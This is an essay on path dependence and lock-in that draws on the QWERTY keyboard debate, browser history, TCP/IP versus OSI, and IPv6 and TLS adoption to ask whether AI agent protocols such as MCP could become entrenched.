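In the popular version of the story, QWERTY won because of Frank McGurrin, a court stenographer who had memorised Remington's keyboard. In Cincinnati on 25 July 1888, he defeated Louis Taub, who hunted for the keys on a rival machine, the Caligraph. Liebowitz and Margolis searched the New York Times for 1888 and 1889 and found many other contests. McGurrin won one in New York at 95.8 words a minute, but May Orr reached 95.2 and M. Grant 93.8. In early 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which did not have a QWERTY keyboard, and a colleague typed 129 blindfolded.

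McGurrin was therefore neither the only touch typist nor clearly the fastest. The contests are weak evidence about the layouts because, as Lewin points out, the competitors differed in ability and training.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that rival keyboards had a fair chance. In the 1880s and 1890s, most offices that bought a typewriter had no typists yet, so the manufacturer of a better keyboard could have trained people from scratch. Typewriter companies ran placement services for typists as late as 1923, and in the 1930s changing the keys on an old machine cost only $5. David had drawn the opposite conclusion from the low cost of changing machines, since it let every manufacturer switch to QWERTY once enough typists knew it. A test of how quickly beginners in the 1890s learned QWERTY and the Ideal keyboard would help decide between the two conclusions, but neither David's 1985 paper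 nor the Reason article includes one.

Computer users can now change their keyboard layout for free. Galbraith and Kay regard QWERTY's survival even so as perhaps the strongest evidence against lock-in. It shows that hardware costs no longer keep people on QWERTY. But users who switch still have to retrain, and they will find QWERTY on almost every other computer they use.

### Three degrees of path dependence

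Liebowitz and Margolis complained more broadly that economists used one term for three different situations. They distinguished the three in their 1995 paper *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History*.

First-degree path dependence involves no error. The designers of an agent protocol might call a field "tool" when "function" would have worked just as well. All later developers have to write "tool", but they lose nothing by it.

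In second-degree path dependence, people regret a choice even though they could not have made a better one with what they knew at the time. Suppose the designers limit each tool's description to 500 characters because current models handle long texts badly. Two years later, models can read whole books, and the limit has become a nuisance, but thousands of servers depend on it. Setting no limit would have been better, but nobody could have known that when the choice was made. Liebowitz and Margolis do not consider this inefficient in any meaningful sense.

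The third degree is an avoidable error that people could still remedy. Suppose that a protocol is about to launch without a way to verify a server's identity, although engineers have already tested one. Adopting the verification method would cost each of 1,000 firms 5 and save each of them 20 in fraud, but only if they all adopt it. Each firm expects the others not to adopt it, so none does, and together they forgo a net gain of 15,000. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees are common, but they argue that the third depends on restrictive and implausible assumptions. In this example, anyone who noticed the forgone gain would have a reason to organise an agreement among the firms and take a share of it.

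The industry's choice of QWERTY in the 1890s could not have been a third-degree error relative to Dvorak's layout, because that layout did not exist until about four decades later. Choosing QWERTY over the Ideal keyboard could have been such an error, since the Ideal was on sale at the time, but David calls it "more sensible" without giving any typing speeds. Staying with QWERTY after 1936 would be a third-degree error only if the benefits of switching exceeded the costs, and the typing tests do not show this.

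### What David says he has to prove

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that path dependence can be established without showing inefficiency. He argued that it is enough to show that, at some turning point in history, more than one path was possible and each would have been stable once people were on it, and that whatever selected the path had little to do with the consequences that interest economists today. A "historical accident" in this sense can be a perfectly rational decision. Establishing market failure takes separate evidence that the same feedback kept prices from guiding people to the best outcome.

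David also objected to where his critics placed the burden of proof. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David called this reasoning circular because it assumes that markets would correct any failure. A change can benefit society without being profitable for any one firm. He asked why critics of the market should have to show that its errors are large when its defenders did not have to show that they are small.

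In 1985, however, David had called QWERTY "the wrong system", which is a claim about efficiency. His question about the burden of proof is fair in a debate between economists, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to pay for a switch to a new agent protocol. The company needs an estimate of what the old protocol costs it.

### A layout designed for a machine that disappeared

Kay's research on the original typewriter suggests that QWERTY was a very good layout in 1873. The machine had 44 typebars in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. With 26 letters and only 18 other characters to put between them, some letters had to be neighbours. Kay counted how often letters on neighbouring bars follow one another in books of the period. The counts below come from his 2011 paper, from Galbraith and Kay, and from Kay's 2013 paper *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization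 of QWERTY*, which used Remington's slightly different 1896 layout for the Dickens novel.

| Layout | Risky pairs in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* | Risky pairs in Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | 158 |
| Dvorak | 2,358 | 5,099 |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | 9,649 |

Twain's book has about 145,000 words. Someone typing it on Sholes's machine would have typed a risky pair about once every 1,000 words with QWERTY, once every 61 with Dvorak and once every 26 with the alphabetical layout.

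In 2011 Kay thought that this kind of evidence strongly supported David and Arthur. By 2013 he attributed QWERTY's success to technical merit instead of historical accident, and in 2025 he and Galbraith rejected path dependence as an explanation. The counts refute the idea that the layout was arbitrary, but they are consistent with David's 1999 definition, because Sholes's efforts to prevent jams had nothing to do with what would suit a touch typist or a computer user. Remington stopped making this kind of typewriter in 1915, and the layout is still in use more than a century later.

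Galbraith and Kay attribute QWERTY's survival to its other merits. They found that six of the ten most common English letter pairs, and four of the five most common three-letter groups, alternate between the hands, which tends to make typing faster. They believe other layouts are at best slightly better, which isn't enough to justify switching. However, they measured how often the hands alternate, not how fast people type when they have learned each layout from the beginning.

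They also found an early description of a switching cost. In November 1872, before Remington had agreed to make the machine, Sholes's partner James Densmore wrote a letter on a newly rearranged keyboard and complained, "I had to unlearn as well as learn." By the end of the letter he was getting used to the new layout and thought the change made little difference, but he added that it was better to have all the machines alike.

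### Head starts in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment avoids one difficulty of the historical debate, because the experimenters decide which option is inferior. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had participants choose repeatedly between competing platforms. In sixty rounds, the participants never got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a substantial head start, according to the result quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). Hossain, Minor and Morgan's *Competing Matchmakers* (2011) reports similarly that when platforms differed mainly in quality, the market always tipped to the more efficient one, even when both could have survived in theory.

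Sixty successes do not rule out occasional lock-in. If lock-in occurred in one market in twenty, the chance that sixty independent markets would all avoid it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. The participants also did not have years of practice to unlearn. *The Qwerty Phenomenon* argues that earlier studies rejected lock-in because they left out status quo bias, people's tendency to prefer what they already have.

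The result also depends on the payoffs. *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (Heggedal, 2012) began with a market in which participants moved almost perfectly to the better platform, even when the worse one started with a monopoly. The effect disappeared after an apparently harmless increase in some payoffs for outcomes outside equilibrium, meaning those in which at least one participant would have done better with a different choice. The increase did not change which platform was better for everyone or which was safer by the usual theoretical measure. The experiments therefore show that people can often abandon an inferior platform, but they do not show that people will do so reliably.

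### How to measure harm from an agent protocol

QWERTY has persisted through changes in technology that removed its original purpose, but nobody has established that its persistence causes large harm. The more credible estimates of Dvorak's advantage range from nothing to about 6 percent of typing speed, before accounting for retraining. A claim that MCP or A2A has locked its users into a bad design would need better evidence than either side has produced in the keyboard debate.

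Showing that an agent protocol is inferior would require a direct comparison with a specific alternative, in which the same models attempt the same tasks through both protocols. The testers should have no stake in either protocol and should spend equal time tuning each one, since unequal treatment of the two groups weakened the Navy study. They could measure the share of tasks completed, the cost per task and the number of security failures. If agents complete 90 percent of tasks with one protocol and 92 percent with the other, a test needs about 3,200 tasks on each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Running that many tasks is feasible with software, though it would be impractical with typists.

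The gain then has to exceed the cost of switching. Suppose a better protocol would save a firm $4,000 a year and switching costs $10,000, even if all firms move together. If the protocols would stay in use for five years, the savings are worth about $15,200 today at an interest rate of 10 percent, so the firm loses about $5,200 by staying. If a third protocol is likely to replace both in two years, the savings are worth only about $6,900, and the firm is right to stay. The harm from lock-in is this net loss added up across all users, and it depends on how long the protocols would remain in use.

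Even a large net loss would not prove that network effects were responsible, since firms may not know about the alternative or may not trust it. A researcher could test this by offering a group of firms that work together the chance to move on the same day. If they accept after each has refused to move alone, a lack of coordination was probably holding them back. To show a third-degree error in the original design, the researcher would also need evidence from before its release, such as a warning to the designers that included a workable alternative.

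## What stayed fixed when the leading web browser changed?

The languages used to write web pages have stayed in use as the leading browser changed, much as QWERTY outlived the machine Sholes designed it for. The web's history is much better recorded. Netscape Navigator, Microsoft's Internet Explorer and Google's Chrome have each in turn been the most popular browser, the program that fetches and displays web pages. The pages consist mainly of HTML, which marks up text and images, and JavaScript, a language for small programs that run inside the page. Chrome still has to display pages written for Navigator, and it still reproduces some of Navigator's mistakes.

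### Two changes of leader

The table's shares for the 1990s come from the court's findings of fact in the antitrust case United States v. Microsoft, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2006) has put online. eWeek's *Internet Explorer Dips in Popularity* (2004) gives the figure for 2004, and The Next Web's *Chrome overtakes Internet Explorer as most used browser* (2012) gives those for 2012. The rest are from StatCounter, a company that measures web traffic. A dash means the source has no figure.

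| Date | Navigator | Internet Explorer | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | over 80% | about 5% | – | – |
| November 1997 | 55% | 36% | – | – |
| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | – | – |
| June 2004 | – | 95.7% | – | – |
| January 2009 | – | 65.4% | 27.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2012 | – | 32.1% | 25.6% | 32.4% |
| September 2026 (desktop) | – | – | 6.0% | 65.7% |

Browser share figures are approximate. Fortune's *Chrome explodes at the expense of IE* (2010) reports that, for September 2010, StatCounter put Internet Explorer at 49.87 percent and Net Applications put it at almost 60. StatCounter counts page views, while Net Applications counts visitors. Such differences are far too small to explain the changes of leading browser.

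### How Internet Explorer overtook Navigator

At the end of 1996, the Microsoft executive James Allchin could not see how Internet Explorer would win. He warned a colleague in an email, included in the findings on the U.S. Department of Justice site, that "once people are used to a product it is hard to change them". He wanted to use Windows, an advantage Netscape didn't have.

Most people got their browser with a new computer or an internet subscription, so Microsoft concentrated on computer makers and internet providers. From July 1995, its Windows licence prohibited computer makers from removing Internet Explorer. A maker could still add Netscape's browser, Navigator, but would then have to test two browsers and take support calls from customers who confused them. In 1996 Microsoft moved browser code into files that Windows itself needed, so that deleting them would cripple the computer.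 It later delayed Windows 98 until Internet Explorer 4 was ready to ship with it. Netscape could still offer downloads, but these were slow and intimidated many beginners. It could also post discs to people's homes, but recipients used fewer than 2 percent of such discs as intended.

The court found that Internet Explorer had to become good before any of this could work. By late 1996 the average user could not tell the latest versions of the two browsers apart. But superior quality can't explain Internet Explorer's rapid gain in share, which began months before the release of version 4, the first version to beat Navigator in a significant number of reviews.

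Microsoft replied that it had included the browser in Windows 98 to meet customers' needs, and that Netscape itself had boasted of virtually unlimited distribution. The trial judge rejected this defence. According to Scoop's *Conclusions of Law* (2000), he ruled that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, attempted to monopolise the browser market and tied the browser to Windows. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the ruling on maintaining the monopoly, reversed the one on attempted monopolisation and sent the one on tying back for reconsideration.

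Economists who studied the contest also gave distribution more weight than quality. In *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choices*, Bresnahan and Yin (2005) found that distribution had a larger effect than technical improvements on which brand people used and whether they used the newest version. Timothy Bresnahan called browser users "rationally ignorant" in a talk summarised in the Chicago Fed's *The Economics of Standards* (2004). Most took the browser that came with their computer because comparing browsers wasn't worth their time. In a 2011 draft, *Information Acquisition and Consumer Choice*, Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin concluded that the effort of learning about new versions did far more to keep people on a default browser than either the trouble of downloading or the similarity of the products.

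Timing made distribution powerful. Navigator's early lead should have been hard to overturn in a market with network effects, and Bresnahan and Yin (2004), in *Standard Setting in Markets*, explain the reversal partly by the rapid growth in demand. Some arithmetic shows why growth matters. Microsoft's data for the second half of 1997 showed that only 39 percent of new users chose Navigator. Suppose that a market starts with 100 users, 80 of them on Navigator, and that none of them ever switches:

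- If 10 newcomers arrive, Navigator's share falls to 83.9/110, or 76 percent.
- If 100 arrive, it falls to 119/200, or 60 percent.
- If 300 arrive, it falls to 197/400, or 49 percent.

Microsoft could therefore take the lead without persuading any Navigator users to leave. In Arthur's model, the newcomers would have joined the larger network. But both browsers displayed most of the same pages, and this compatibility worked like a nearly perfect adapter, so people who browsed the web had little reason to choose the larger network.

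### How Internet Explorer lost its lead

Microsoft then almost stopped developing its browser. Joel on Software's *Internet Explorer 7.0* (2003) complained of "virtually no work" on it for a couple of years. Neowin's *Internet Explorer's Days Aren't Numbered* reported that a Microsoft manager had said there would be no further standalone releases. After a series of security problems in mid-2004, its usage share fell to 93.7 percent by September, according to eWeek's *Internet Explorer Loses More Market Share*. That November, the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation released Firefox 1.0, a successor to Navigator. In February 2005 Bill Gates announced a new standalone version of Internet Explorer, which eWeek described as "a complete about-face". It arrived in October 2006, five years after its predecessor.

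Google released Chrome in September 2008. Chrome used WebKit, the engine Apple had developed for Safari, so it could display existing pages from the first day. It became the most used browser in May 2012, when every new Windows computer still came with Internet Explorer. Being the default is therefore a large advantage but not a decisive one, at least when the default product has fallen behind and switching requires only a short download.

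Google had strong distribution, since it advertised Chrome on its search page and paid other companies to include it with their software. Phones later added to Chrome's lead. Statista's *Web Browsers* attributes Chrome's 47 percent share of mobile browsing in June 2017 to its presence on Android devices. Neglect, compatibility and distribution favoured Chrome at the same time, and market shares alone can't show how much each contributed.

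### Why every browser claims to be Netscape

A browser identifies itself in each request with a line of text called the user-agent string. Navigator's string began with "Mozilla", the browser's code name. Navigator supported features that the older browser Mosaic did not, such as frames, which divide a page into separate panes. Leenheer explains in *A brief history of the User-Agent string* that web developers therefore made two versions of their sites and sent the better one to any browser whose string began with "Mozilla".

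The first Internet Explorer identified itself truthfully, and websites sent it the plainer versions of their pages. According to Pike's *User Agents of Change*, the next version's user-agent string began with "Mozilla/1.22 (compatible; MSIE 2.0". Jamie Zawinski of Netscape blamed "ill-advised webmasters", and conceded in *user-agent strings* (1998) that Microsoft had made its browser misidentify itself because its users could not otherwise see many pages properly.

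Later browser makers faced the same problem and added more names. Chrome's string, as given in WHATWG's *Compatibility*, contains its own name and five others: Mozilla, AppleWebKit, KHTML, Gecko and Safari. WHATWG, which is run by the main browser makers, maintains the HTML standard. Its *System state and capabilities* still requires a browser to return "Netscape" when a script reads the application's name, 18 years after Netscape's owner ended support for Navigator.

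Browser makers have managed to trim the user-agent string. When Gombos (2011) proposed this for WebKit in *Simplify the UA string*, another developer warned that sites would "certainly break". Chrome has kept the format that old pages expect but removed much of the information in it. It now gives only its main version number and reports every Android phone as "Android 10; K".

The same thing happened with mobile pages. Apple and Google gave new layout features the prefix "-webkit-" to show that the features belonged to one engine, but developers used them so widely that competitors had to copy them. WHATWG's compatibility standard now lists more than 50 such names that every browser must accept. Mozilla's *Compatibility/Mobile/Non Standard Compatibility* ranked by urgency the features that Firefox still needed, using Microsoft's list for Edge as a guide.

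### Errors that nobody can correct

Brendan Eich wrote the first version of JavaScript at Netscape in ten days in May 1995. When a script checks the type of "null", which stands for no value, JavaScript mistakenly returns "object". This happened because Eich's program stored a type code with each value, the code for objects was zero, and null was all zeros. Google's engineers later tried to correct this in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but the change broke many existing sites, and the committee that maintains the language rejected it.

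Even adding a new feature can break old pages. In 2018 the committee wanted to add a function called "flatten", which turns nested lists into a single list. A test version of Firefox with this function broke a site that used MooTools, a once-popular code library with its own "flatten". The committee named the new function "flat" instead.

A small amount of breakage can deter a browser maker. Suppose a correction breaks one site in 1,000 and each user visits 200 sites. Each user then has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of meeting at least one broken site. Those sites still work in other browsers, so users will blame the browser that changed. The people who could repair the pages may have abandoned them years ago, and they lose nothing if the browser loses users.

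### XHTML 2 and HTML5

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which then maintained HTML, tried to start again with XHTML 2, publishing the first draft in August 2002. XHTML 2 followed the rules of XML, which require software to stop at the first syntax error, so one missing tag could replace a whole page with an error message. It also replaced familiar parts of HTML, including its forms, and was not backward compatible. Browser makers would have had to support it alongside HTML, and authors would have had to rewrite working pages.

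In 2004 Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead. Most participants at a W3C workshop voted against the idea, so the two companies founded WHATWG with Apple and did the work there. Their design became HTML5. It specified exactly how a browser should display badly written pages, based on what existing browsers did with them, and it added features such as built-in video, which authors could adopt one at a time. The W3C accepted WHATWG's work as its starting point in 2007 and closed the XHTML 2 group at the end of 2009.

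XHTML 2 had official backing and a cleaner design, but each author and browser maker would have had to do the work of adopting it long before enough others had done so to make it useful. The first adopters of HTML5 lost nothing. The outcome doesn't show whether the web would now be better off with XHTML 2.

HTML5 also made it possible to remove Adobe's Flash, a plug-in that had supplied most of the web's video and animation. In July 2017 Adobe and the main browser makers announced that support would end in December 2020, and it did. Developers had a replacement and more than three years' notice, and because all the browsers dropped Flash together, none lost users to a competitor that still ran it.

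### ActiveX in South Korea

In South Korea, even the browser was hard to replace. In the 1990s, US export rules restricted strong encryption. Zawinski notes that Netscape's user-agent strings marked the strong American version "U" and the weak international version "I". South Korea's information security agency developed its own cipher, SEED, and banks delivered it through ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let web pages run ordinary Windows programs but worked only in Internet Explorer.

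The United States relaxed its export rules in 2000, which removed the original reason for the design. But South Korean financial regulations required customers to use a government-accredited digital certificate for online banking and larger card purchases, and the certificate software depended on ActiveX. Customers could install Firefox for free, but they still needed Internet Explorer to pay bills online. A bank that wanted to drop ActiveX needed another way to comply with the regulations.

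The government dropped the certificate requirement for online card purchases in 2014, after complaints that foreign fans of a television drama could not buy the heroine's coat from Korean shops. A law that ended the certificates' privileged status took effect in December 2020. In the meantime, many sites had replaced ActiveX with other security programs that customers still had to download.

Internet Explorer had been dominant almost everywhere, but most other countries did not depend on ActiveX for so long. This suggests that the security rule sustained the dependence more than the browser's market share did. A regulator that requires a particular agent protocol, instead of a level of security that several protocols could meet, would risk creating the same kind of dependence.

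### Third-party cookies

A cookie is a short piece of text that a site stores in the visitor's browser, for example to keep the visitor logged in. Netscape introduced cookies in 1994. A third-party cookie comes from another company whose content appears on the page, often an advertising network, which can then recognise the same person on thousands of sites. The first internet standard for cookies, published in 1997, called for browsers to refuse third-party cookies by default, but Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers continued to accept them.

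Apple's Safari has blocked all third-party cookies by default since March 2020, and Firefox has confined each one to the site where it was set since 2022. In January 2020 Google said that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. It postponed the deadline three times and restricted them for only 1 percent of users, starting in January 2024. That July it proposed asking users to choose instead. In April 2025 it dropped the proposed prompt and left the cookies in place, and in October it retired most of the technologies it had designed to replace them.

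Safari's users manage without third-party cookies, so old pages can't be the main reason Chrome kept them. The larger obstacle was money, because publishers and advertisers depended on the cookies and Google itself earns most of its revenue from advertising. Britain's competition authority also feared that removing them would favour Google, which has plenty of other data about its users. Apple could make the change alone for its own users, but changing most of the web required Google's consent because it had the leading browser.

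### Replacing a product and replacing an interface

The leading web browser has been replaced twice, and each time people reached the same pages through different software. Replacing the interface would require the pages to change too, and that has rarely happened. Compatibility helps to explain both results. Chrome displayed old pages, so users could switch to it and web developers had no reason to rewrite those pages.

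For agents, the AI application is the product and MCP is the interface, so anyone who predicts lock-in needs to specify which one they expect to last. A firm could keep all its tool servers while replacing Claude with a competitor's application that also supports MCP. The first company to lead the market could therefore lose its position while the protocol survived, including its flaws.

Like web pages, tool servers have many different authors, some of whom stop maintaining them. If a new version of MCP breaks an abandoned server, its users may blame the application that adopted the new version.

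A language model tolerates some changes that a browser would not. If a developer renames a weather tool's input from "city" to "location", a script that still sends "city" fails, but a model reads the tool's current description before each call and will usually fill in the new field correctly. This tolerance extends only to what the model reads. The client software handles message formats, login and the protocol version, and a mismatch in any of these stops the exchange before the model sees anything. A model may also misread a changed field and return a plausible but wrong result, where a script would have stopped with an error.

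Abandoned servers may also stop working sooner than abandoned web pages. A simple page from 1998 is a file that can sit untouched for decades. Many tool servers pass requests to another company's service, and they fail when that service changes or their access expires. Once a server has failed this way, MCP's maintainers gain nothing by staying compatible with it.

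## Why did the internet's protocols win, and why are they hard to replace?

The protocols that carry web pages are older than HTML and JavaScript, which outlasted two leading browsers. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each computer a numerical address and moves data towards it in small packets. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts the packets in order and resends any that go missing. Engineers call the pair TCP/IP. In the 1980s, most governments and large computer companies expected a rival family of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), to replace TCP/IP.

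### Government support for both sides

The historian Andrew Russell tells OSI's story in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013). The British computer industry proposed the project at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 1977, with French and American support. Its founders wanted computers of different makes to work together, which would expose IBM and the telephone monopolies to competition. By the mid-1980s, OSI's supporters included IBM itself, Digital Equipment, General Motors and governments across Europe, North America and Asia. TCP/IP came from a much smaller group of researchers working for ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Even the Defense Department endorsed a 1985 recommendation to move from TCP/IP to OSI.

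The US government then wrote OSI into its purchasing rules. From 15 August 1990, federal agencies had to ask for OSI protocols whenever they bought network products with functions equivalent to OSI's. The revised rule, NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), allowed agency heads to grant waivers in exceptional cases and agencies to buy other protocols in addition to OSI "for the indefinite future". An agency could therefore buy an OSI product, never install it and do its work over TCP/IP.

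Observers cited by Tech Monitor in 1994 said that this usually happened and that most OSI technology bought under the rule stayed in its wrapping, but Tech Monitor gave no count. Bradner (1994) also wrote in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* that TCP/IP use had kept growing despite the rule, though he helped run the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TCP/IP.

A federal panel concluded in May 1994 that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs, according to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994). The panel's work drew 81 comments, according to NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*. American organisations supported it by two to one, while comments from abroad opposed it by three to one. A year later, the government dropped its requirement that agencies buy products using the rival OSI protocols, in NIST's *Approval of Federal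 Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995).

### Why OSI was late

OSI's committees often settled disagreements by including every option. Telephone engineers wanted each conversation to have a fixed path through the network, computer engineers wanted packets to travel independently, and OSI allowed both. Maathuis and Smit's *The Battle Between Standards* describes the same pattern in the layer that does TCP's job, where the committees agreed on five classes of protocol instead of one. A trade magazine estimated in 1987 that fully testing a single OSI transport protocol would take 100 million scenarios. Companies also had to pay for copies of the OSI standards, while anyone could read the TCP/IP standards at little or no cost.

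ARPA paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the Berkeley version of Unix, which many universities used. From 1985, the National Science Foundation required any university that took its money for an internet connection to use TCP/IP.

OSI's rules let every interested party take part, and some, notably IBM, used this to slow the work down. TCP/IP's designers worked in a small community with a single main funder. Russell's history uses this contrast to correct the popular story that nimble engineers defeated bureaucrats, and he titled a chapter of his later book (2014) "The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s." Both protocol families had official backing, but TCP/IP's backers paid for working software and gave it away, whereas OSI's backers told agencies to buy products that were often not ready. This difference matters for any government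 considering a purchasing rule for agent protocols.

### Did the better protocol win?

Maathuis and Smit asked whether TCP/IP's victory over OSI was a case of third-degree path dependence, which Liebowitz and Margolis defined in the QWERTY debate as an avoidable and remediable error. They collected expert assessments from the technical press of the time and found that most favoured TCP/IP. OSI had better security and a more capable file-transfer protocol, but its products were slow, expensive and late. Maathuis and Smit concluded that no harmful lock-in had occurred.

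Maathuis and Smit's method can't fully separate TCP/IP's quality from its head start. Liebowitz and Margolis call one standard superior if it would be worth more than the other at any equal market share, but in 1989 TCP/IP products carried 15 percent of network traffic at multinational companies and OSI products carried 2 percent. Maathuis and Smit also list widespread expertise among TCP/IP's advantages, though that expertise came from its large installed base.

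Noel Chiappa, who took part in these events, wrote in a 2013 reply to Russell that the head start in users "was really a Big Deal". The US standards agency wrote in a 1994 comparison, quoted by Maathuis and Smit, that the situation might have been quite different if competitively priced OSI products had been widely available before TCP/IP became entrenched. TCP/IP was probably the better choice for most buyers by 1990, partly because others had already chosen it.

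Dave Thaler and Bernard Aboba reached a similar view in RFC 5218, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (2008), which compared protocols that had succeeded with others that had not. RFCs are the series in which the internet's engineers publish standards and advice. The two most important conditions for early success were that a protocol met a real need and that people could adopt it one at a time and still benefit. Technical quality was usually not a primary factor.

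One flaw in TCP/IP was already visible during the contest. An IP address has 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. In July 1992 several of the internet's leaders recommended considering an OSI protocol with longer addresses as the replacement. According to Russell, hundreds of engineers protested and then removed those leaders. Crocker, who was on the IETF's steering group at the time, calls this account "a gross mischaracterization" in *OSI* (2013). He believed the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of winning, and that the engineers objected to leaders choosing it before the evaluation was over.

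The internet had about 200,000 computers in 1990 and millions by 1994, so replacing the Internet Protocol in 1992 would have been far cheaper than replacing it a few years later. The change might still have been slow, because the OSI protocol was no more compatible with existing equipment than IPv6, the replacement the IETF eventually chose.

### The ARPANET changes protocol

The internet's engineers had replaced a protocol before, when they moved ARPA's network, the ARPANET, from NCP to TCP/IP. In *NCP/TCP transition plan*, Postel (1981) told each organisation on the network to begin work on TCP/IP by 1 January 1982 and set 1 January 1983 as the date for a complete switch. Until then, a computer could run both protocols, and relay machines connected computers that ran only NCP to those that ran only TCP/IP.

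Smallberg (1982), in *Who Talks TCP?*, tested 315 computers on the ARPANET and linked networks on 7 December 1982, 25 days before the deadline for switching to TCP. Only 83, or 26 percent, accepted a remote login over TCP, partly because some machines were switched off or never offered logins. InternetNews' *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline* puts the number of ARPANET computers in 1983 at about 400, so by either count the switch involved a few hundred machines.

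The deadline worked because ARPA could enforce it. Vint Cerf (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, recalls that every computer on the ARPANET "had to change or drop off the net". ARPA's engineers could disable NCP across the whole network, and did so twice during 1982 to prove it. In December, 130 computers were listed as offering logins over TCP, and 64 of them accepted one in a test. When Smallberg repeated the test on 22 February 1983, 181 of 234 did.

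The ARPANET's switch from NCP to TCP/IP in 1983 followed more than a year of preparation, during which both protocols were in use, although people often call it a "flag day", on which everyone changes at once. Thaler (2017) writes in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* that a flag day becomes impractical or even impossible when many organisations are involved. The alternative is to run both protocols for a period, which costs more. The old protocol may also keep spreading in the meantime, making it harder to remove.

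### Thirty years of IPv6

In December 1995, the IETF published IPv6 to replace IPv4, the existing version of IP. IPv6 has 128-bit addresses, enough for any foreseeable number of devices. It carried about 1 percent of internet traffic in 2013, according to IEEE Spectrum. The share of Google's users who connect over IPv6 rose from about 10 percent at the start of 2016 to about 30 percent in 2020, and was approaching half by 2025. After three decades, the internet was therefore only about halfway through a change that took the ARPANET about a year.

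The first reason IPv4 is hard to replace is that IPv6 is not directly compatible with it. An IPv4 packet has only 32 bits for each address, and IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long, so a computer that supports only IPv4 can't reply to one that has only IPv6. A website that moved entirely to IPv6 would lose every visitor who still had only IPv4. Early adopters therefore ran both versions, which added work and still required IPv4 addresses.

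The second reason is that address sharing was a cheap substitute. A home router gives each device in the house a private address, and the devices share one public address on the internet. The router tells their connections apart by port number, a 16-bit label on each packet. One address has about 65,000 ports, so if an internet provider reserves 1,000 ports for each customer, about 65 customers can share an address. At $40 per address, that is around 60 cents per customer. Sharing makes it harder for outside computers to start a connection to a device in the house, but most people never notice.

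Third, the benefits of moving to IPv6 depended on other people moving too. Suppose that address-sharing equipment costs a provider $5 per customer each year when all traffic uses IPv4, and proportionally less as traffic moves to IPv6. Running IPv6 alongside IPv4 costs another $3. If 10 percent of traffic can use IPv6, the provider saves 50 cents on address sharing but loses $2.50 overall. It breaks even only when 60 percent of traffic can use IPv6, which requires both the customer and the website to support it.

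The first companies to adopt IPv6 were those that would benefit even if others didn't switch. Mobile operators such as T-Mobile in the United States and Reliance Jio in India had to connect huge numbers of phones, which would otherwise have required a great deal of address-sharing equipment. They gave the phones IPv6 addresses and used adapters to reach the IPv4 internet. Large websites risked losing users to competitors, because enabling IPv6 might break the connection for a few of them. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, persuaded competing companies to enable it together, first for a one-day trial in June 2011 and then permanently in June 2012. Some participants found no problems during the trial and left IPv6 on. Thaler attributes the success of the 2012 event largely to the coordination between companies.

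In 2003, Maathuis and Smit treated IPv6 as evidence that flaws in TCP/IP could be fixed, writing that it might now solve the address shortage. The internet did keep growing, but for many years address sharing, rather than IPv6, made that growth possible.

### Devices that reject unfamiliar traffic

A new protocol can fail even when both ends support it. Firewalls, filters and address-sharing routers sit between the two computers, and many examine passing traffic. Their makers often program them to expect the kinds of traffic in use at the time. Ossification, in its original sense, occurs when these devices drop anything else, so that the protocol can no longer change in practice even though its specification allows it.

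Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts web traffic, ran into this problem with version 1.3. A browser begins a TLS connection by sending the number of the newest version it supports. A server that supports only an older version should reply with that version. In tests, a few percent of servers dropped the connection instead. They had never received a number higher than 1.2, so nobody had noticed the fault. The designers froze the old version field at 1.2 and put the real version in a separate list.

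Further tests ran into trouble with devices between the browser and the server. In early 2017 Google turned on TLS 1.3 in Chrome, and filtering equipment from Blue Coat blocked the connections. Many school laptops in Maryland went offline, and Google turned TLS 1.3 off again. The designers then added several elements that had no function in the new version, including an extra message, so that the start of a TLS 1.3 connection looked like the resumption of a connection under an older version. Failures fell to about the level of TLS 1.2, and the IETF published the standard in August 2018.

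Google began developing QUIC, a newer protocol that does much of TCP's work, in about 2012. QUIC travels inside packets of an older and simpler protocol, UDP, because many network devices discard any transport protocol they don't recognise. But one firewall maker had programmed its product to identify QUIC by the first byte of each packet. When Google changed a single setting in that byte, the firewall let a few packets through and then blocked the rest. The standard version of QUIC, which the IETF published in 2021, encrypts almost everything except what the network needs to deliver the packet, so devices can't read the encrypted details and come to depend on them.

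Morabito and Tatipamula cite QUIC, which needed years of standardisation and significant redesign after it left Google, as a warning about protocols that start in one company. But Google controlled both a popular browser and some of the busiest websites, so it could test a change on real traffic within weeks and withdraw it if it failed. The redesign also shows that a widely used protocol can change substantially when the same company runs both ends of the connection.

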